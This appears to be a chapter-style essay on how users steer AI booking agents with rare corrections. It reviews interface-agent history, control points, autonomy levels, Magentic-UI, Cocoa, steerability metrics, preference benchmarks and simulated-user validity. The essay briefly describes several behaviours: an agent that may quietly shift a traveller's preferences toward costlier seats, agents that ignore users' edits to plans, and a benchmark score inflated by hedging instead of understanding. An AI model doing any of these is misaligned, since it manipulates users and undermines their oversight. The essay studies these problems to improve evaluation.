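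A traveller's corrections wouldn't reveal that the agent had changed her preferences. If she comes to like whatever the agent books, she corrects it less often, just as she would if it had learned what she liked. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to know how her preferences would have developed without the agent, which nobody can observe for one person. But the developer could compare groups of travellers by offering premium seats to a randomly chosen group and later asking both that group and the rest what they would pay for one.

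For a single traveller, the agent could keep a record of her early choices. After a year, it might tell her that she used to book ordinary seats and now spends €900 more on premium ones, and ask whether she wants to continue. That would at least let her notice the change, although she would be answering after she had grown used to the comfort.

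## Interfaces that make a few signals count for more

The traveller could influence her agent more, without correcting it more often, if each signal determined more of its later choices. Suppose that in March, instead of replying "not this early", she had typed "nothing before eight on work trips" into a settings page. That rule would apply to every work trip for the rest of the year. But she has to find the page, the agent has to follow the rule, and she has to notice if the rule turns out to be wrong.

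In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should learn what people want by watching them, or give them better controls.

### Maes and Shneiderman

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, proposed software that watches a user sort her email or arrange her meetings. It stores each situation along with what she did. In a new situation, it looks at the N most similar ones in its memory, predicts the action they best support, and calculates its confidence:

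confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) / (d₂ / n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) / N

Of the N situations, n₁ are close enough to count and support the predicted action, and n₂ are close enough to count but support a different action. The distances to the nearest situation of each kind are d₁ and d₂. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose the agent compares a new trip with five earlier ones. The traveller chose an aisle seat on four, the nearest at a distance of 0.2 from the new trip, and a window seat on one, at a distance of 0.5. The agent's confidence in an aisle seat is 0.9. If only two of the four aisle bookings were close enough to count, its confidence would drop to 0.48.

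The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent makes a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report she can inspect. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the agent would book the aisle seat in the first case and suggest it in the second. She can set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are hard to reverse. (In Horvitz's later ask-or-act rule, similar thresholds follow from the costs of errors and interruptions.)

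Maes and Kozierok tested seven meeting agents with simulated users. Over several months' worth of meetings, the agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, and almost all of the wrong ones were low-confidence.

Ben Shneiderman preferred what he called direct manipulation, in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated the two approaches. Their main premises have held up unevenly:

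| Premise | Whose | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| People have too many tasks to do them all, so they must delegate some | Maes | Well. People now delegate programming, research and shopping |
| Agents can be useful where mistakes are cheap | Maes | True, but agents now also delete email and spend money |
| People need to predict and control software if they are to take responsibility for it | Shneiderman | Well. Much recent work on agents tries to restore this control |
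| A good display lets people find what they want themselves | Shneiderman | True for well-organised data, but it doesn't help with tasks they would rather not do |
| Ordinary language has failed as a way to operate computers | Shneiderman | Badly. It is now the usual way to instruct an agent |

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must understand what an agent does and be able to take back control. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does, if the part people operate stays predictable. His own camera was unpredictable to a colleague who used it to photograph one of their debates. The colleague didn't know that its autofocus, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent, focused on whatever was in the centre, so almost all of his pictures showed a sharp background poster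 and blurred speakers.

Learning by watching is also more limited for delegated agents. Maes and Kozierok's agents could learn this way because the user was still doing the task. Once the traveller hands over her bookings, the agent can observe little except its own choices, so it depends on whatever controls she has for giving feedback.

### Six points of control

A user can steer an agent before, during and after a task. The six main ways differ in how many later decisions one signal governs:

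| Point of control | Example | What the signal fixes | Later decisions it governs | Cost to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating goals and limits | "Nothing before eight on work trips" | Which options are acceptable | Departure times on all later work trips, if the agent stores the rule | A minute, plus any good flights the rule excludes |
| Editing a plan | She adds "compare trains first" | How the agent goes about this task | The remaining steps of one trip | Reading every plan |
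| Setting permissions | No payment above €400 without approval | What the agent may do alone | Every later payment | A minute, plus later approval requests |
| Pausing | She stops a booking midway | That the current action should not continue | The rest of one task | Watching the agent |
| Reviewing results | She rejects an itinerary | That this result is wrong | One booking, unless the agent learns from it | Reading each result |
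| Undoing | She cancels within the free period | The harm from one action | Usually one | Noticing in time |

The signals that govern the most decisions also take the least attention per decision. If reading and approving the plan for one booking takes $2 worth of the traveller's attention, forty bookings take $80 worth. Setting a standing limit takes her a minute, once, but a mistake in the limit affects every booking it covers.

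Letting the user undo an agent's actions teaches the agent little, but it can reduce how much the agent needs to know before acting. If the user can cancel any flight for free within a day and usually notices mistakes by then, an average error might cost her $20 instead of $60. If each question costs her $5, the agent should then ask only when its chance of error is above 1 in 4, instead of 1 in 12.

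A permission also differs from a stated limit because software enforces it, not the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) describes the harness, the software layer that connects a model to its tools, memory and permission boundaries. If the harness blocks payments above €400, the limit holds even when the model has lost or misread her instruction. The harness can't enforce "avoid stressful connections" this way, because someone first has to define "stressful".

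### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* groups agents by the role their design gives the user. The same booking agent, with the same abilities, could operate at any of the five levels:

| Level | Role of the user | How the traveller would book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She searches for flights herself, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can edit the agent's results or take over |
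| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences, and she replies with comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only in specified risky situations, such as a large payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books alone, and she can only monitor it |

If a user acting as a collaborator dislikes a flight, she can replace it in the itinerary herself. A consultant may only be able to describe the change and rely on the agent to interpret her description.

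*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the levels describe how the developer designed the agent, not how the user behaves. An approver who clicks "allow" without reading is in practice an observer, and the traveller, who reacts to two bookings in forty, is close to one.

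She can also take different roles for different choices. She could collaborate on the plan for an unfamiliar trip, approve payments, and let the agent choose seats.

### Magentic-UI

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, built an open-source agent at Microsoft that combines most of these controls. A central program, the Orchestrator, directs separate agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It treats the user as another member of the team. A task goes through five stages:

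1. **Planning together.** If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and work begins only when she accepts the plan.
2. **Sharing the work.** She can pause the agent, use its browser herself and hand control back. The Orchestrator can also give her a step, such as a test that blocks automated visitors. Its instructions are to ask for help only after the other agents have tried. If the plan stops working, it writes a new one and asks her to approve it.
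3. **Approving actions.** The developer marks each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs her approval, and scrolling never does. For a click, which might do anything, a language model decides whether to ask.
4. **Checking the result.** She can ask follow-up questions or look through the agent's actions and screenshots.
5. **Saving the plan.** A language model can turn the record of the task, including her messages, into a reusable plan. She can edit it, run it again or attach it to a similar request.

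The last stage could let a single correction apply to later tasks. If the traveller tells the agent during one booking to include the baggage fee when it compares prices, the agent can repeat that step in later bookings by using the saved plan. But a saved plan describes how to do a task, and Magentic-UI has no separate record of her preferences. She would also have to remember to attach the plan, or turn on a feature that finds relevant plans automatically.

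#### How much help it needed

Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, file handling and calculation. A language model played the user, either a stronger model than the one running the agents or the same model with notes on how to solve each question.

| Condition | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
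| No user | 30.3% | None |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with notes | 51.9% | 10% |

In tasks where the agent asked the user with notes for help, it asked 1.1 times on average. Across all tasks, it asked about once in every nine. These few requests may not explain all of the improvement from 30.3% to 51.9%, because the simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied an answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent produced none. Those answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The researchers could settle this by separately scoring the tasks where the agent produced its own answer.

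They call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real people can step in at any time. That seems too confident, since real people can also ignore a request for an hour, and few have notes on the solution to a task they are delegating.

#### Twelve people try it

Mozannar and colleagues then watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. They gave the system a usability score of 74.6 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Their main complaint was slow responses.

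Seven participants edited a plan before accepting it, usually to add a personal preference. Many also wanted to change it later because they couldn't foresee every decision. For example, a traveller might not think about layovers until she sees one.

Participants wanted the agent to ask before it made payments or sent emails, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four asked for a third option besides approving or refusing. This would make a rare signal much more informative, because a user could reply "yes, but with a later return flight" and tell the agent what to do next instead of only stopping it.

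Four participants wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Without that option, a user who finds an early mistake may have to choose between repeating the whole task and accepting a flawed result. Some participants accepted flawed results. One saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. If the agent had counted her silence as approval, it would have wrongly learned that the list was complete.

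### Cocoa

A plan is more useful for steering if the user can change it after seeing some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for scientists designed around this idea. The agent works inside a document, where a researcher highlights a question and chooses one of several proposed plans. She can edit, add or delete steps and assign each to herself or the agent. The agent pauses when it reaches one of her steps.

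In Cocoa, a user can run the whole plan or one step at a time. They can also correct a step's output, for example by removing irrelevant papers, before the agent uses it in the next step. If they change a step so much that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces those later steps. In a travel plan, changing "find flights to Madrid" to "find trains to Madrid" would also remove the step about checked baggage. One edit can therefore settle several later decisions, although some users wanted to keep the old steps for reference.

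Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, on questions from their own projects. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system towards something helpful was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. Neither ease of use nor the usefulness of the results differed significantly.

In sessions of about 25 minutes, participants spent 54% of their time reading output when using chat and 34% with Cocoa. The share spent correcting output rose from 3% to 15% with Cocoa, which let them click on the thing they wanted to change.

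Participants reported feeling more in control, which isn't the same as steerability in the sense used here. The study didn't measure whether an edit changed what it should and left everything else alone. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the editable plan, because the chat window lacked all of Cocoa's other controls too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a chat agent with an editable plan would have been another strong baseline.

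Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly to save time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, such as deciding on a project's main idea or reading papers closely. These seven had volunteered to continue, so they may have liked the system more than the others did. Both studies also depended on people who wanted to be involved in the work, whereas the traveller would not want to do half the steps of a booking herself.

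### Profiles the user can read and correct

Someone who won't look at every plan might still look at a short profile once or twice a year. The traveller's could contain these lines:

- Work trips: no departures before noon.
- Pays up to €70 more for a direct flight.
- Prefers aisle seats.

She would see at once that the agent had read too much into "not this early", and could change noon to eight. She would not have learned this from its bookings. She might also notice that €70 is what she paid in September, not the most she would pay. Correcting the two lines would improve the agent's choices on many later trips.

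In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman praised Maes's principle "Make the user model available to the user" but complained that most work on agents ignored it. Some recent systems follow it. CIPHER stores preferences as readable text, and many coding agents read a file of standing instructions that the user can edit.

Maes and Kozierok's agent could explain a suggestion by showing the user similar cases from her past, which is easier to understand than an abstract rule. It also kept ratings that affected many predictions, such as how important each colleague was. After a wrong suggestion, it asked her whether one of these ratings had caused the mistake and, if so, adjusted it. One answer about a colleague could therefore change how the agent handled all of that colleague's meetings.

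Some researchers were sceptical of rules that users write themselves, because the user has to see that a rule would help, write it in a formal language, and update it as her habits change. Language models have largely removed the need for a formal language, since she can now write in plain English. The rest of the work remains, so an agent that drafts the rules and asks her to correct them will probably work better than one that asks her to write them from scratch.

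There is little direct evidence on whether people maintain such profiles. Mozannar and colleagues left memory out of their user study because the study was too short. In Cocoa's week-long trial, three of the seven participants wanted to see more clearly what information the agent was using, which suggests some demand. But people who want to see a profile may not keep correcting it over the following year. A developer could find out by giving a random half of users a profile page, counting their edits, and comparing the two groups' errors in later tasks.

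The evidence on whether agents obey written preferences is better, but discouraging. In the TellOnce diagnostic, giving models every written rule raised the share of checks they passed by only 23 percentage points. At that rate, a rule that applied to forty bookings would change the outcome of only about nine. Explicit checks helped more, so software needs to check each booking against the profile, and the user needs to know which lines the software enforces and which the agent only reads.

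### If most people keep the defaults

Most people may not use these controls. Cocoa's users edited only about a third of the steps in its plans, even though the researchers were watching and the plans concerned their own work. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said she was lenient with plans because she didn't yet understand what the system could do.

Suppose a default setting suits 70% of travellers, and one in five of the others changes it. The setting then suits 76% of them. A default that suited 80% would serve more travellers even if nobody changed it.

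But people do change some defaults. Cocoa's lab participants gave the agent steps that the plan had assigned to them, and most Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again. In both cases, the default gave them work to do. The traveller would probably also change a setting that sent her three messages per booking. But a setting that hides cheaper early flights doesn't bother her, so nothing prompts her to change it.

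Developers should take the most care over defaults whose drawbacks users can't see. For these, asking one question during setup may be more useful than adding a permanent control that few people will find.

### If the agent departs from the plan

A second objection is that an agent may not follow its plan. Several people in the Magentic-UI study found that the agent followed plans faithfully, but three said it didn't account for their changes. One had asked for weekend prices and got Monday's. Another noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, and decided to trust it anyway.

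An agent that follows its plan still has to decide whatever the plan leaves out. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used. A two-step plan such as "find a flight to Madrid, then book it" leaves all eight of the traveller's choices open. If she approves it, the agent learns almost nothing about her preferences, although she may feel that she has checked its work.

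A longer plan would settle more questions in advance, but five participants already found the plans wordy or the steps overloaded. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which can specify more complicated procedures, but chose ordinary language because most users can't easily read code. Newer models may follow plans more closely than the 2024 and 2025 models in these studies, but they would still have to interpret a vague plan.

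Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so reviewing a plan can catch a wrong approach early, but the action itself still needs a check. When an agent books travel, for example, the harness could compare the booking with the plan and the traveller's profile just before payment, and show the traveller only the differences, such as a stop in Lyon when they asked for a direct flight.

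## How steerability is measured

After the traveller says "not this early", a developer can measure how far the agent's later bookings move towards what she asked for, what else changes, how long the change lasts, and how much effort the correction took. The developer can correct one of two copies of the agent, then run both on the same later trips. This is better than only counting early flights after the correction, because some trips have no early flights to choose.

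Suppose she meant her correction to cover work trips but not holidays, and the test gives these results:

| Later trips | Early flights, uncorrected copy | Early flights, corrected copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 work trips | 5 | 1 | The correction works |
| Next 10 work trips | 5 | 3 | Half of the effect has worn off |
| 20 holidays | 10 | 6 | The correction has a side effect |

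The effort was one short message.

### Steering error

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, give formulas for the intended change and the side effects. They treat each result as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Let z₀ be the starting point, z* the point the user wants, and ẑ the point the model reaches. The steering error is the distance between ẑ and z*, which they split into two parts:

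miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (distance from z₀ to z*)

orthogonality = (error at right angles to that direction) / (distance from z₀ to ẑ)

Miscalibration shows whether the model changed the right thing by the wrong amount. Orthogonality measures side effects.

Suppose the traveller asks for a flight two hours later, and one is available at the same price. The agent instead books one that leaves three hours later and costs €80 more. If one hour and €20 each count as 0.1, she asked for a move of 0.2 in time. The agent moved 0.3 in time and 0.4 in price, a distance of 0.5. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

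These figures depend on how each attribute is scaled. If €40 counted as 0.1, orthogonality would fall to 0.55. Chang and colleagues scaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of their source texts ran from 0 to 1, but a particular user may care much more about one attribute than another. Miscalibration and orthogonality also have to be read together, because an agent that ignores the traveller has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1.

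#### Side effects in rewritten text

Chang and colleagues tested language models on rewriting text, using fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The 2,048 requests gave unusual combinations, such as "more formal but shorter", as much weight as common ones. The median steering error of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.72, the best of any model on a single attempt. Larger models were better at changing an attribute by the right amount but caused nearly as many side effects as smaller ones.

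One reason is that models treat some attributes as linked. When asked to make a text harder to read, they also made it more formal. Llama's steering error was 0.40 when the user wanted reading difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.54 when she wanted them to move in opposite directions. A booking agent that associates later flights with expensive airlines might have similar trouble with a request for a later but cheap flight.

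Telling the models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning on a small model, with only two attributes, cut the mean steering error from 0.30 to 0.12, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which kept its side effects low. After training, side effects were about equally common whether the two attributes had to move together or apart. Chang and colleagues count this as progress, but the gap closed mostly because side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.32 on requests where the attributes had to move together, while barely falling on requests where they had to move apart.

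Each request in this study was a single exchange, so the study did not measure how long a change lasts or how much effort it takes.

### Five tests for agents

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that include her preferences. For the shop and the airline, the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received the information she needed. Making an unwanted change to a reservation and ignoring the request therefore both count as failures, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

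In June 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone tasks. Newer agents do better. In the 2026 FABLE experiment, the agent without FABLE completed 85% of its airline tasks. On the phone tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled the phone directly.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) comes closer to the traveller's case. It gives an agent a trip to plan for a simulated user who only hints at her preferences. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say that her schedule is packed. The simulated user gives a hint when the agent asks about the right subject, or when the conversation has made no progress for a while. For each part of the trip, the agent scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another that meets all her preferences, and 0 for anything else. GPT-4o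 had the highest average score in July 2025, at 0.33. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered more preferences (34% against 27%) but scored 0.31, so finding out what the user wants doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow 31 preferences about how they work, such as how often they ask for confirmation. A simulated user expresses one of these preferences through her behaviour without stating it. The test measures the share of tool calls that are correct, and four language models separately rate the quality of the interaction from 1 to 5. In February 2026, agents that had seen one earlier conversation with hints of the preference scored 3.88 on average for following it, compared with 3.28 for agents that hadn't. Their tool calls were also slightly more accurate.

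The agents given the earlier conversation were also told to infer preferences from it, so the instruction may account for some of the gain. Giving other agents the same instruction with a different user's conversation would show how much. The four models under test also served as the judges, though their ratings for preference-following correlated fairly well (0.75) with those of five volunteers on a small sample.

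*MemoryArena* (2026) tests whether an agent can use what it learned in earlier sessions. Each task consists of linked subtasks. In travel planning, the agent has to keep track of preferences and constraints, according to *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026). The main scores are the share of tasks whose last subtask the agent solves and the share of all subtasks it solves. A softer score also gives credit for meeting some of the constraints. In August 2026, *Harness the Memory* (2026) reported that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had soft scores of only 2.6% to 4.0% on 270 group trips, whichever memory system it used. These scores don't show which memory system works best, because a better memory won't help much if the model can hardly plan a trip.

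The fifth test is ClawArena. The 2026 TellOnce study used it to count the preferences that systems violated after the corrections had stopped. Even the best system violated at least one preference on more than a third of questions.

None of the five measures all four parts of steerability separately:

| Test | Movement towards the request | Side effects | Duration | User's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
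| tau2-bench | Part of task success | Part of task success | No | No |
| UserBench | Options that fit her preferences | No | One conversation | Number of turns |
| PrefIx | Rated by language models | Partly, through errors in tool calls | From one conversation to the next task | Rated by language models |
| MemoryArena | Part of task success | Not separately | Several sessions | No |
| ClawArena, as used for TellOnce | Violated preferences | Partly, through task scores | After corrections stop | Up to 240 corrections allowed |

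### Task success and preference-following

A test of steerability should report how often the agent completes the task, how often it follows the user's preferences, and how often it does both on the same task. For example, an agent might book a valid 6:10 ticket to the right city but ignore the traveller's correction, or it might follow the correction but fail to book a flight. A single score can make either result look acceptable.

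UserBench shows that a score can rise without the agent understanding the user any better. When Qian and colleagues let agents offer several options for each part of the trip and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, but the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. It probably scored higher by covering more possibilities, not by learning what the user wanted. Combined scores can hide the same problem, as when FABLE's reward rose mainly because of the length of its answers.

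### A fixed budget of corrections

A test of sparse feedback should also limit how many corrections the agent receives. Suppose agent A follows 55% of a user's preferences after two corrections and 95% after two hundred, while agent B follows 75% and 85%. A would score higher on a test with two hundred corrections, but the traveller, who gives two a year, would be better off with B. Developers could report the score after 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 corrections, so that users could find the score closest to the number they give.

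Once the correction budget is used up, the simulated user should stop correcting the agent, because further corrections could account for a low number of faults. The remaining tasks should include some that the correction covers and some that it doesn't, spread over enough sessions to show whether the effect fades. The PAHF and TellOnce experiments withheld corrections in their final phases, but only after users had been free to correct the agent many times.

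An agent that receives only two corrections may do well because they happened to be the two most useful ones. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with different pairs of corrections for faults that a real user would be likely to notice.

### Simulated users compared with people

Most results on steerability are based on simulated users, who answer promptly, want the same thing throughout and notice every mistake. If the traveller notices and corrects 14% of mistakes, as estimated earlier, her agent receives about one correction for every seven mistakes, while a simulated user who corrects everything would give it seven corrections for the same seven.

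Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared people with 31 simulators on every task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) used participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and a small set of tasks that ranged widely in difficulty.

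| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451 | About 340 |
| Tasks | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50%, set by the choice of tasks |

Both studies suggest that simulated users make agents look better on average. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. The simulators gave more details at once and were less likely to express anger than people were. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and a prompt based on these findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

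The bias can go in either direction. Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of US participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. Part of this may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time, so new simulated runs of the tasks that always failed would probably have produced some successes too.

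The average also hides differences between users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but in only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the agent's success rate with the second group.

Simulated users are also unreliable as judges. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants, and it was considerably more positive than they were about using the agent again. Tau-bench's automatic check often disagreed with people too. People judged that 71% of the conversations it failed were successful, and that a third of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see the company's database and may not know that the agent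 changed the wrong order.

Simulators also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues checked 100 airline conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer had made an error in 47 of them. In 13, the error prevented the agent from completing the task, so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 87%.

Neither comparison with people tested steerability over time. The participants played customers in single conversations and had nothing of their own at stake. It is still unknown how they would correct an agent that booked their own flights for a year.

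### The case for simulation

Simulation allows comparisons that are impossible with people. The two-copy test at the start of this section requires the same user to take identical trips with two agents, correcting one and saying nothing to the other. A real traveller can't repeat the same year with a second agent. The developer also knows a simulated user's preferences exactly, and can cheaply repeat a test hundreds of times. Running every task in tau2-bench once cost about $40 in 2025.

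A biased success rate may still be good enough for choosing between agents. If every agent scores ten points too high, the best one still comes first. Neither study can show whether biased scores preserve the ranking, because the people in each used only one agent. In the Q-OIL pilot with robots, simulated and real supervisors produced the same ranking, which is mildly encouraging.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators. For steerability, the smaller set should include corrections and the tasks that follow them, because a simulator that converses realistically may still correct the agent far too often.

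### What a field study would need

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) argues that evaluation has to consider long-term effectiveness and user satisfaction as well as correct answers. For a booking agent, this means following people who book trips with their own money and then take them. Unlike paid volunteers, they have a reason to read the itinerary, because they will have to get up for any 6:10 a.m. flight it includes.

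The study could randomly assign travellers to two groups when they first correct the agent. The agent would fix the current booking in both groups but apply the correction to later trips in only one. The agents would be identical until the first correction, so any later difference between the groups should come from whether the agent applied that correction to later trips.

A study would need to cover weeks of use at minimum, and even that is short when feedback is sparse. Our traveller makes about six bookings in eight weeks. With a 5% chance of correcting the agent on each one, only about 26% of travellers like her would correct it at all in that time. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of travellers who are happy with their next relevant booking. They would need about 150 people in each group who had corrected the agent, and therefore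 more than 1,100 participants in total. They would also need time after each correction to observe the next trips. A year-long study would need fewer participants and would show whether the effect lasts.

The traveller should make the final judgement after the trip, without relying on the agent's own records. A separate program could save the flights available at each booking. Some weeks later, the researchers could show her a few of these lists, chosen at random and with the agent's choice unmarked, and ask which flight she would have wanted. They could then give her the airline's records of what she paid and what was included. This would reveal any cheaper flight the agent left out. She might still misremember the trip, or have come to like whatever the agent books, so the researchers should also ask both groups about their preferences before the study.
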